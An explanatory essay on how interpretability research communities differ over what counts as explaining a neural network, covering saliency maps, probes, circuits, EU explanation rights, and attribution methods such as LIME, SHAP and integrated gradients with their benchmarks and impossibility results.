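# Why interpretability communities disagree about what counts as having explained a model

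## How separate communities came to explain neural networks

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what trained neural networks have learned and why they produce their outputs. It is needed because engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the rules the trained network follows. The trained network is a very long list of numbers with no explanation of what they do. Since about 2013, several groups of researchers have worked on this problem with different tools and for different audiences. Some accept a score for each part of an input as an explanation. Others want information recovered from the network's internal activity, a concept that people already have a word for, or an algorithm traced step by step through the network. Much of their disagreement comes from differences in whom they were first trying to convince.

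### What is inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, its weights. The function consists of small units, or neurons, which sit in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. One common kind of neuron computes

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

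where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are weights and b is one more adjustable constant. The result, a, is an activation. Weights stay the same whatever the input, while activations change with every input.

A language model's weights start out random. During training, the model predicts the next word of real text, and the training procedure keeps changing the weights slightly to reduce the error. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight changed a little, and so determines which way to change it. The same calculation works for other pairs of quantities. For example, the gradient of a network's "cat" score with respect to the pixels of a photograph gives a number for every pixel. The first saliency maps were pictures of those numbers.

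Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each token, which every layer updates. Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token to another. For the token at position t, a head computes a fraction α for that position and for every earlier position s, with the fractions adding up to one, and then outputs

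$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, V x_s$$

where x_s is the list of activations at position s and V is a table of weights that selects what to pass on. People call the fractions "attention weights", which is unfortunate, because they are activations and differ from sentence to sentence. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that became a standard test subject for interpretability, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. After its last layer a language model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability of coming next.

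All these numbers are stored in a computer's memory, so a researcher can change any of them and run the rest of the network as before. An intervention means changing part of a network's input or internal state and observing what happens to its output. Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Boston University, describes a simple case in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. A researcher might only observe that one neuron is active when a model is about to write French. If the researcher intervenes by increasing the neuron's activation and the model writes more French, that is some evidence about causes.

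### Four answers to "why Mary?"

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Why does it score "Mary" higher than "John", which appears twice and more recently?

Someone who works on input attribution would give each word of the prompt a number for how much it raised or lowered the score of "Mary". The first "Mary" would presumably get a high number. The second "John" might too, since replacing it with "Mary" would change the right answer.

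Someone who trains probes would collect a layer's activations on thousands of sentences of this type and train a small classifier to predict, for example, which name occurred twice. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, they would answer that the layer's activations contain the identity of the repeated name. A researcher in the concept-based tradition would start from a human concept, perhaps "the person who receives something", and gather examples with and without it. They would then find a direction in activation space that separates the two sets and measure how the score for "Mary" changes as the activations move along that direction.

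A circuit researcher would want to know which attention heads take part and what each one does. The sentence comes from circuit research. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues traced a circuit in which some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one to the output.

All four answers could be true at once, but the communities disagree about which of them, if any, would be enough. Asking for the "why" doesn't settle this, because researchers use the word differently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of circuit research and related work, reserves "why" for explanations of a system's outputs and "how" for accounts of its internal workings. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra says most research on the insides of finished models is about how they work, and she looks for the why in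 training. In her usage, "why Mary?" has a fifth answer, which describes how training produced such heads in the network.

### Saliency maps, users and regulators

People looked inside neural networks long before any of these communities existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, goes back to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that a network could learn neurons with recognisable meanings, and to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. During the 1990s other researchers extracted finite state automata, which are small explicit rule systems, from similar networks. This was quite close in spirit to tracing a circuit, but these early studies did not form a field.

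A field began to form around images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman computed the gradient of an image classifier's score with respect to each pixel and displayed the result as a picture, called a saliency map. Many variants followed, and they were appealing because anyone can look at a picture. It also helped that researchers then treated image classification as core machine learning and language as one application among others. Saphra went through the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and found that over three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where language researchers publish. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe use this count to argue that, to most people in machine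 learning at the time, interpretability meant saliency.

A wider movement, explainable AI, grew around saliency, and people outside research did much to shape it. Its typical audience was people who had to act on a prediction, such as doctors or loan officers. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin put that audience's question into the title of a much-used 2016 paper on attribution, *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a four-year Explainable AI programme in 2017. It asked research teams for systems that users could understand, trust to the right degree and manage, and it wanted the explanations tested on people, for instance by whether users were satisfied and did their tasks better. The label spread at about the same time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database and found two works under "explainable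 artificial intelligence" for 2017 and 22 for 2018, with rapid growth after that.

Concept-based work began in the same years, partly for the same readers, such as doctors, who do not think in pixels. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues matched single neurons in image networks against a large collection of labelled concepts. Late in 2017, Been Kim and colleagues at Google first circulated their method of testing with concept activation vectors, which lets a person define a concept by supplying examples and then measure how strongly a classifier's output depends on that concept.

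Law added to the pressure for explanations. In 2016 the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that it would create a "right to explanation" for people subject to automated decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. The GDPR mentions obtaining an explanation of a decision only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble, while its binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Other lawyers thought those words amounted to a right to explanation anyway. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely sided with them, in a case where a company had refused a woman a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she could demand an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to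 her data. It added that giving her a complex formula or algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. An exact statement of the algorithm, which circuit researchers seek, can therefore fail as an explanation in law.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a more explicit right. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the article unchanged. A person can ask for an explanation when an organisation has used the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, if the person thinks the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. "High-risk" here refers to uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and eligibility for public benefits. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure,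 which is also on the list. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require an account of the network's internals, which an organisation that bought its system from someone else could seldom give.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and its list of exceptions does not mention Article 86. But an amendment from July 2026 postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the Annex III uses, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Both European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* give this date. Because the right depends on a system being high-risk, it looks hard to invoke before then, though a lawyer could argue that Article 86 refers to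 Annex III directly. Many existing systems may remain outside the Act for longer. Under the amended text, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the classification rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that people use "interpretability" to refer to several different properties. They may want to trust a model, learn about causes in the world from it, know whether it will still work in new conditions, get information that helps a human decide, or check that decisions are fair. They also differ in what they accept as interpretable. Lipton distinguished transparency from explanation after the fact. A model can be transparent because a person could work through its whole calculation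 in reasonable time, because each of its parts has an intelligible meaning, or because its training procedure is well understood. Explanations after the fact, such as saliency maps or verbal justifications, may tell a user something useful without showing how the model works. Lipton also concluded that simple models are not automatically more interpretable. For example, a linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs is no easier to work through by hand than a neural network.

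In Lipton's terms, a saliency map for the Mary sentence is an explanation after the fact, and a circuit is an attempt to give the parts an intelligible meaning. GPT-2 small has more than 100 million weights, too many for anyone to work through by hand. Lipton's point about mixed aims still holds, even within a single community, where a method that serves one aim may not serve another. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 138 people in language research about why interpretability matters. Understanding models' capabilities and limitations was a reason for 90% of them, explainability for users for 66%, and improving what models can do for half.

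### Language researchers and the problem of convincing explanations

Researchers in natural language processing, the study of language by computer, built a separate field from about 2016. They occasionally borrowed saliency maps, but they mostly pursued their own scientific question, which was whether networks trained on raw text learn the structures that linguists describe. Probes suited that question well, and between 2016 and 2019 researchers used them to produce a large catalogue of what activations contain, from sentence length to syntactic categories. This work was intended for other scientists rather than end users.

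Many of these researchers had trouble finding that audience at first. The first BlackboxNLP workshop was held in 2018 and, by Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In 2020, ACL added an interpretability and analysis track to its main conference. Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 papers in that track at the two leading language conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track they compared.

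Researchers in the field also argued among themselves, most heatedly over whether a transformer's attention weights explain its outputs. Part of the disagreement was over whether an explanation must, by definition, be true to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

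The Mary sentence shows how much a convincing explanation can differ from a faithful one. A person asked why the next word is "Mary" will say something like "because John wouldn't give a drink to himself", which is a good reason and one that everyone finds convincing. A network that discards whichever name occurs twice and copies the other would also produce "Mary", but the person's reason would be false for that network, which need not represent giving, drinks or selves at all. The faithful explanation is the rule about repeated names, even though it looks odd.

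Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that human judges should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because they do not know how the model reached its output and can only report what sounds right to them. For the same reason, they rejected comparing an explanation with the words that human annotators marked as important. This conflicts with much of explainable AI, which had treated user satisfaction as a sign of success, although user studies remain a sensible way to find out whether an explanation helps users. They also thought it hopeless to demand perfect faithfulness. Any explanation short of the full model is an approximation, so a critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong, and a pass-or-fail standard would reject every such explanation. They asked researchers instead to measure the degree to which a method is faithful on particular models and tasks.

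### The word "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020 in the online journal Distill. The researchers studied image networks neuron by neuron and tried to work out their algorithms from the weights between neurons. Olah has since said that shortly before he left Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, a senior colleague who had been put off the whole subject by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would distinguish his work from saliency maps and get such people to take a second look.

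In computer vision, mechanistic interpretability did differ from earlier work. Some of its researchers then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the programme turned to language models. Nelson Elhage and colleagues there compared it to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. But language researchers had already spent five years relating models' behaviour to particular heads, neurons and layers, sometimes using interventions. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the newcomers were continuing an existing field, mostly without knowing it existed. The reading lists in popular tutorials started with work from 2021 or 2022.

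Many of the newcomers also came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning, often because they thought that AI threatened human survival and that understanding models could reduce the danger. A training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, became a common way into the field. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack servers, or at invitation-only workshops. A few argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers saw none of this work, and their absence from the forums may have looked like a lack of interest. Literature databases did not cover it either. In the Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 works on "interpretable machine learning" for 2024 and 23 for their search on mechanistic interpretability,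 and they warn that such counts exclude blog and forum posts.

Funding and student interest followed the new label. Charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct giving to where it does the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people about to start doctorates which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability.

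Complaints started when the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that a prominent paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations had ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others said that particular findings were already known. Publishing in different venues also kept the groups apart. The newcomers preferred general machine learning conferences and their own workshops, and ACL's restrictions on posting preprints, since dropped, further discouraged them from submitting there. In 2023, BlackboxNLP held a panel on the divide and invited researchers from the other group.

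This history comes from one side of the dispute, since both Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in the language tradition. They support the complaints with social media posts, which are good evidence that people were annoyed but weaker evidence of how much work was duplicated. Some of the claims about priority are easy to check, though. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, became a signature tool of circuit research. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide credited it to a paper from that year, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making the subject popular, and they grant that the discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier work, which had mostly described heads one at a time. Induction heads are pairs of heads that together continue a repeated pattern, so that a model given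 "ABABA" predicts "B".

Saphra and Wiegreffe say the two communities share curiosity and a sense of social responsibility, but they attribute the worry about catastrophe mainly to the mechanistic side. They even wonder what will happen to the field's funding if people with that worry lose faith in the method. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite them for a simpler account, in which the two communities shared one goal from the start, AI safety.

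Language researchers meanwhile adopted the label, partly to show that they belonged to the conversation. As a result, it now has four senses, which Saphra and Wiegreffe set out. To compare them, suppose that a group of computational linguists with no ties to the newer community trains a probe on the Mary sentence but doesn't intervene on the model.

| Sense of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Does the linguists' probe count? |
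|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, between input and output | No |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, above all on language models | Yes |

Some researchers on causality want an even stricter technical sense of "mechanistic", which would require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not qualify, because the account of them leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern. In practice, usage has become looser. Andreas remarked in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network", and Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example that supports his view. Nanda's guide listed activation patching as mechanistic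 but listed the 2022 paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic.

By late 2026, "mechanistic interpretability" is usually used in its broad technical sense. Barez and colleagues, with Saphra now among the co-authors, define it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Their survey includes probes, steering (changing activations to influence a model's behaviour) and tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. A year earlier, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had still tried to restrict the term to its algorithmic meaning, the translation of a network's computations into algorithms that people can follow. Researchers who mean the original project of reverse engineering now tend to call it "ambitious", to distinguish it from the "pragmatic" kind that Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted in 2025. A claim that mechanistic interpretability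 will one day catch a deceptive model is therefore most likely about reverse engineering the model's algorithms if it was written in 2022, but may be about a probe if it was written in 2026.

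## Scores for each part of the input

Input attribution, the family of methods that includes the saliency maps Olah wanted to get away from, also has a strong case, which starts with the person affected by a decision. Someone refused a loan has little use for an account of attention heads. They want to know what in their application led to the refusal, and they can read and dispute a short list of factors with a number beside each. Several attribution methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on a system that the bank bought from someone else.

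Scores can also expose a bad model that looked good in testing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. Their attribution method showed that its prediction for one post rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

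The second part of the argument is that the scores should follow from stated rules. Otherwise a bank could try several methods and show the applicant whichever result looked best. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give another reason for rules in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. None of the experimental tests of attribution they could think of separated the faults of the method from the faults of the model, or from the effects of the odd inputs that the test created. They therefore listed properties that any method should have, called axioms, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

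### Four methods and one applicant

A lender's model might score each applicant by the lower of two ratings, income and credit history, so that f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂). An applicant with an income rating of 1 and a credit rating of 3 gets a score of 1. How much of that score is due to each rating?

The oldest of the four methods is gradient saliency. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of an input's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular input x₀ it is approximately so:

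$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + w\cdot(x-x_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The saliency map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, using the largest value across the colour channels. Computing it requires one backward pass through the network. For the loan applicant, income gets 1 and credit history gets 0, because a slightly higher income rating would raise the score but a slightly higher credit rating wouldn't.

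Gradients give misleading scores where a function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though only x could have raised the output.

Ribeiro and colleagues called their method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It divides an input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and makes thousands of variants by switching random parts off. It then runs the model on each variant and fits a simple linear model g to the results, by minimising

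$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where z′ records which parts are on and the weight π is larger for variants closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the scores, and a cap on how many can be non-zero keeps the list short. The user has to choose the distance D, the width σ and what "off" means. Suppose that "off" means a rating of 0, and that each rating switched off halves a variant's weight. A fit to the four possible variants, with a constant term, then gives income and credit history two thirds each. The fitted model predicts 8/9 for the applicant, whose real score is 1.

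Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each one adds. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are the inputs, and the resulting method is SHAP. The score of input i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where F is the set of all inputs and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. This is simpler than it looks. Reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when i appears, and average over every possible order. Let an unknown rating count as 0. If income comes first, the score stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and credit history then raises it to 1. If credit history comes first, the score stays at min(0, 3) = 0, and income then raises it to 1. Each rating contributes 0 in one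 order and 1 in the other, so each gets ½.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose explanation is a sum of scores, only Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and a constant add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score does not fall. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy or consistency, as the 8/9 above illustrates, but Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The proof requires a definition of f(S), which Lundberg and Lee take to be the model's average output given the known inputs. This definition can give credit to an input the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses. The usual shortcut, which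 fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, avoids that problem but may give the model combinations of inputs that never occur.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at, moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

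From a baseline of (0, 0), the applicant's income rating is lower than their credit history rating at every point on the line, so income gets a score of 1 and credit history gets 0. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), an axiom called completeness, so they can't all be zero when the output differs from the baseline output, even if the function is flat around x. An input that never affects the output gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. Two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

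Another of their axioms, implementation invariance, requires that two networks receive the same scores if they give the same output for every input, however differently they compute it. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy it, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SHAP. Two older methods that pass scores back layer by layer, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not. The axiom makes sense for a loan applicant, since the reasons for a refusal shouldn't depend on how the lender's network computes its decision. Circuit researchers, however, want to know how such networks differ internally, and scores that satisfy the axiom can't show this.

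The rules do not single out one method, either. The function and ratings above, though not the lender, come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who used them to show that Shapley values satisfy the same rules but give a different answer. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". The choice of baseline makes at least as much difference. Suppose the baseline is an average applicant, who is rated 2 on both counts and would score 2.

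| Method | Income and credit history, against (0, 0) | Income and credit history, against (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (has no baseline) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.67 and 0.67 | −1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | −1 and 0 |

Compared with the average applicant, income lowers the score from 2 to 1 in either order, and credit history has no effect. Income now hurts the applicant instead of helping, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both columns are correct, but the second is surely closer to what people mean when they ask why they were turned down. Images have no such obvious baseline. The usual choice is an all-black image, so integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that is already black, even if it is part of a black cat.

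### Deleting the inputs that score high

A common way to check scores is to delete the parts of the input that scored highest and measure how far the model's performance falls. The test takes little compute and uses the same model that the scores describe. It assumes that performance falls because information was removed, but a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything the network saw in training, and that alone may make performance collapse.

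*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how serious this problem is by erasing a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network trained on normal photographs classified 76.68% of the clean images correctly, but only 0.5% of the images with pixels erased. New networks trained on the erased images got 63.53% right. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy happened because it hadn't been trained on images like these.

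Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks. The researchers score every image in both the training and test sets, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train five networks from scratch on the result. If a method finds the important pixels, accuracy should fall faster than it does when pixels are removed at random. On three image collections, gradients, integrated gradients and another basic method did no better than random. Two methods that score many noisy copies of an image did far better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes their variance. SmoothGrad, which takes a plain average of the noisy scores, did worse than scoring the image once and required much more computation.

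ROAR's evidence against integrated gradients depends on the assumption that the new networks use the same information as the old one. Suppose a network recognises a species of bird by its beak alone, and an attribution method correctly highlights the beak. ROAR erases it, the new networks learn to use the feathers, and accuracy hardly changes. Hooker and colleagues recognised the problem of redundant inputs and tested several levels of deletion partly for that reason. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing better baselines, describes the difference well: deletion without retraining measures one particular model, while ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

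ROAR also seems to give better scores to smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a run on small images in which accuracy under integrated gradients held up until 70% of the pixels were removed. Methods with smooth maps did best, and when the researchers smoothed the maps of their own method, its result improved to match theirs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias of this kind in ROAR and in a related test, ROAD. One likely reason is that a network can predict scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't predict a missing patch. A method with sharp maps can therefore score badly on ROAR even if it is faithful to the original network.

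### Does an explanation have to exclude the alternatives?

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers read a passage with a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, and then averaged the results using one set of attention weights. Researchers often displayed these weights, which required no extra computation, over the words as an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

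Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with gradients and whether different attention weights would change the prediction. Neither was reliably true. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on a task that separated hockey posts from baseball posts. For a simpler network that handles each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. Then they held the rest of the network fixed and searched, for each text, for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. They often found very different weights that met this limit. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the replacement weights on "was", but the prediction was the same. Jain and Wallace argued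 that both words could not be responsible, so a picture of either set of weights was misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but rejected the argument based on replacement weights. Those weights came from outside the network, which had never learned to produce them. An average IMDb review also has 179 words and the output is one number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights could give that number. Their main objection was that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily *the* explanation, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

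They also ran their own tests, first forcing the attention weights to be equal. On the hockey and baseball task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention barely affected performance there, so the task could not provide evidence for or against attention as an explanation. On predicting diabetes from hospital notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Then they gave different sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the recurrent network's attention, and 0.503 with weights from an adversary, a network they had trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. Results were similar on film reviews, but on a task about anaemia the adversary's weights did as well as the originals.

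The original weights evidently carry information about which words matter. But a second network's ability to use this information does not establish how the first one used it, and by the time a recurrent network computes attention, its representation of each word already includes information about the others. The real disagreement was over whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits. Jain and Wallace had anticipated the reply, and maintained that where several explanations are plausible, the model should highlight all of them. This seems right for the loan applicant, who would want to know whether their credit history would explain the decision as well as their income does. But a researcher who asks what the network did in this case can reasonably give special standing to the weights it actually computed. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) sidestepped the dispute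 by asking why anyone who wants faithful scores for words should use attention at all, when attribution methods are designed to produce them.

### When the methods conflict

The trouble with that advice is that the purpose-built methods often contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often run into this. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They were bothered when two methods picked different top factors, ordered them differently or gave the same factor opposite signs.

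The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six attribution methods on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven inputs. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly reversed order for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when scoring pixels. In a follow-up study, about two dozen researchers and engineers saw conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

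Some of this conflict is harmless, because the methods measure different things. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each input, and the second measures how much each input contributed. The loan applicant's income has a sensitivity of 1 and a contribution of −1 relative to the average applicant, and both numbers are correct. This difference can't explain all of the conflict, though, since SHAP and LIME are both meant to measure something like contribution and still differed a good deal on text.

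*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree on them, to a degree the developer sets. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Correlated inputs are a further problem, whatever the method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a version checked by computer, that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it ranks every pair. If two equally accurate models rely on different members of a correlated pair, a faithful ranking must either change between the models or leave the pair unranked. A lender that retrains its model could therefore refuse the same applicant again but give a different main reason.

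### What a complete set of scores cannot tell anyone

In Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, the problem lies in the axioms themselves. The theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. Complete means that

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where X is drawn from the baseline, which can be a single input or a whole dataset. Linear means here that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

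Suppose that someone wants to use these scores to decide whether the output would rise or fall if the applicant's income went up a little. Any rule for deciding has a specificity, the chance of saying "rise" when that is correct, and a sensitivity, the chance of saying "fall" when that is correct, each for the worst case among the possible models. The theorem is that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

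A person who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets one half for each, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee better. This is easiest to see with a single input and a single baseline point, where completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′). The points x and x′ may be far apart, and a function can slope either way at x without changing that difference. The theorem requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain such functions, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

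So the theorem rules out inferring from the scores alone what would happen if an input changed. People often make this inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. In the lender's case, credit history has a Shapley value of ½ against the zero baseline, yet a better credit rating would not help the applicant.

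To test whether the problem extends beyond contrived worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten ordinary networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets. The image result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment tested single pixels and people read saliency maps by region.

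The theorem does not apply to linear models. For a small enough change to an input, the gradient always correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to that input. Researchers can also skip attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. For ten inputs, and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a 5% change moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem also does not change what the scores originally meant, since they still follow a stated rule for dividing the difference between this output and the baseline's among the inputs. A lender can therefore use SHAP to explain what set an applicant apart from the average applicant, but should rerun the model on a changed application if the applicant asks what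 to change.

### Attribution on language models and inside them

In 2025 and 2026, people mostly use attribution on language models for a quick first look. Barez and colleagues recommend it for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but consider it insufficient for understanding the internal computation. They point to conflicts between methods and to saliency maps that stay much the same when researchers randomise a network's weights. Attribution is also harder to use on long answers, because it normally explains the score of one token. An answer of 300 tokens has 300 sets of scores, and somebody has to decide how to combine them.

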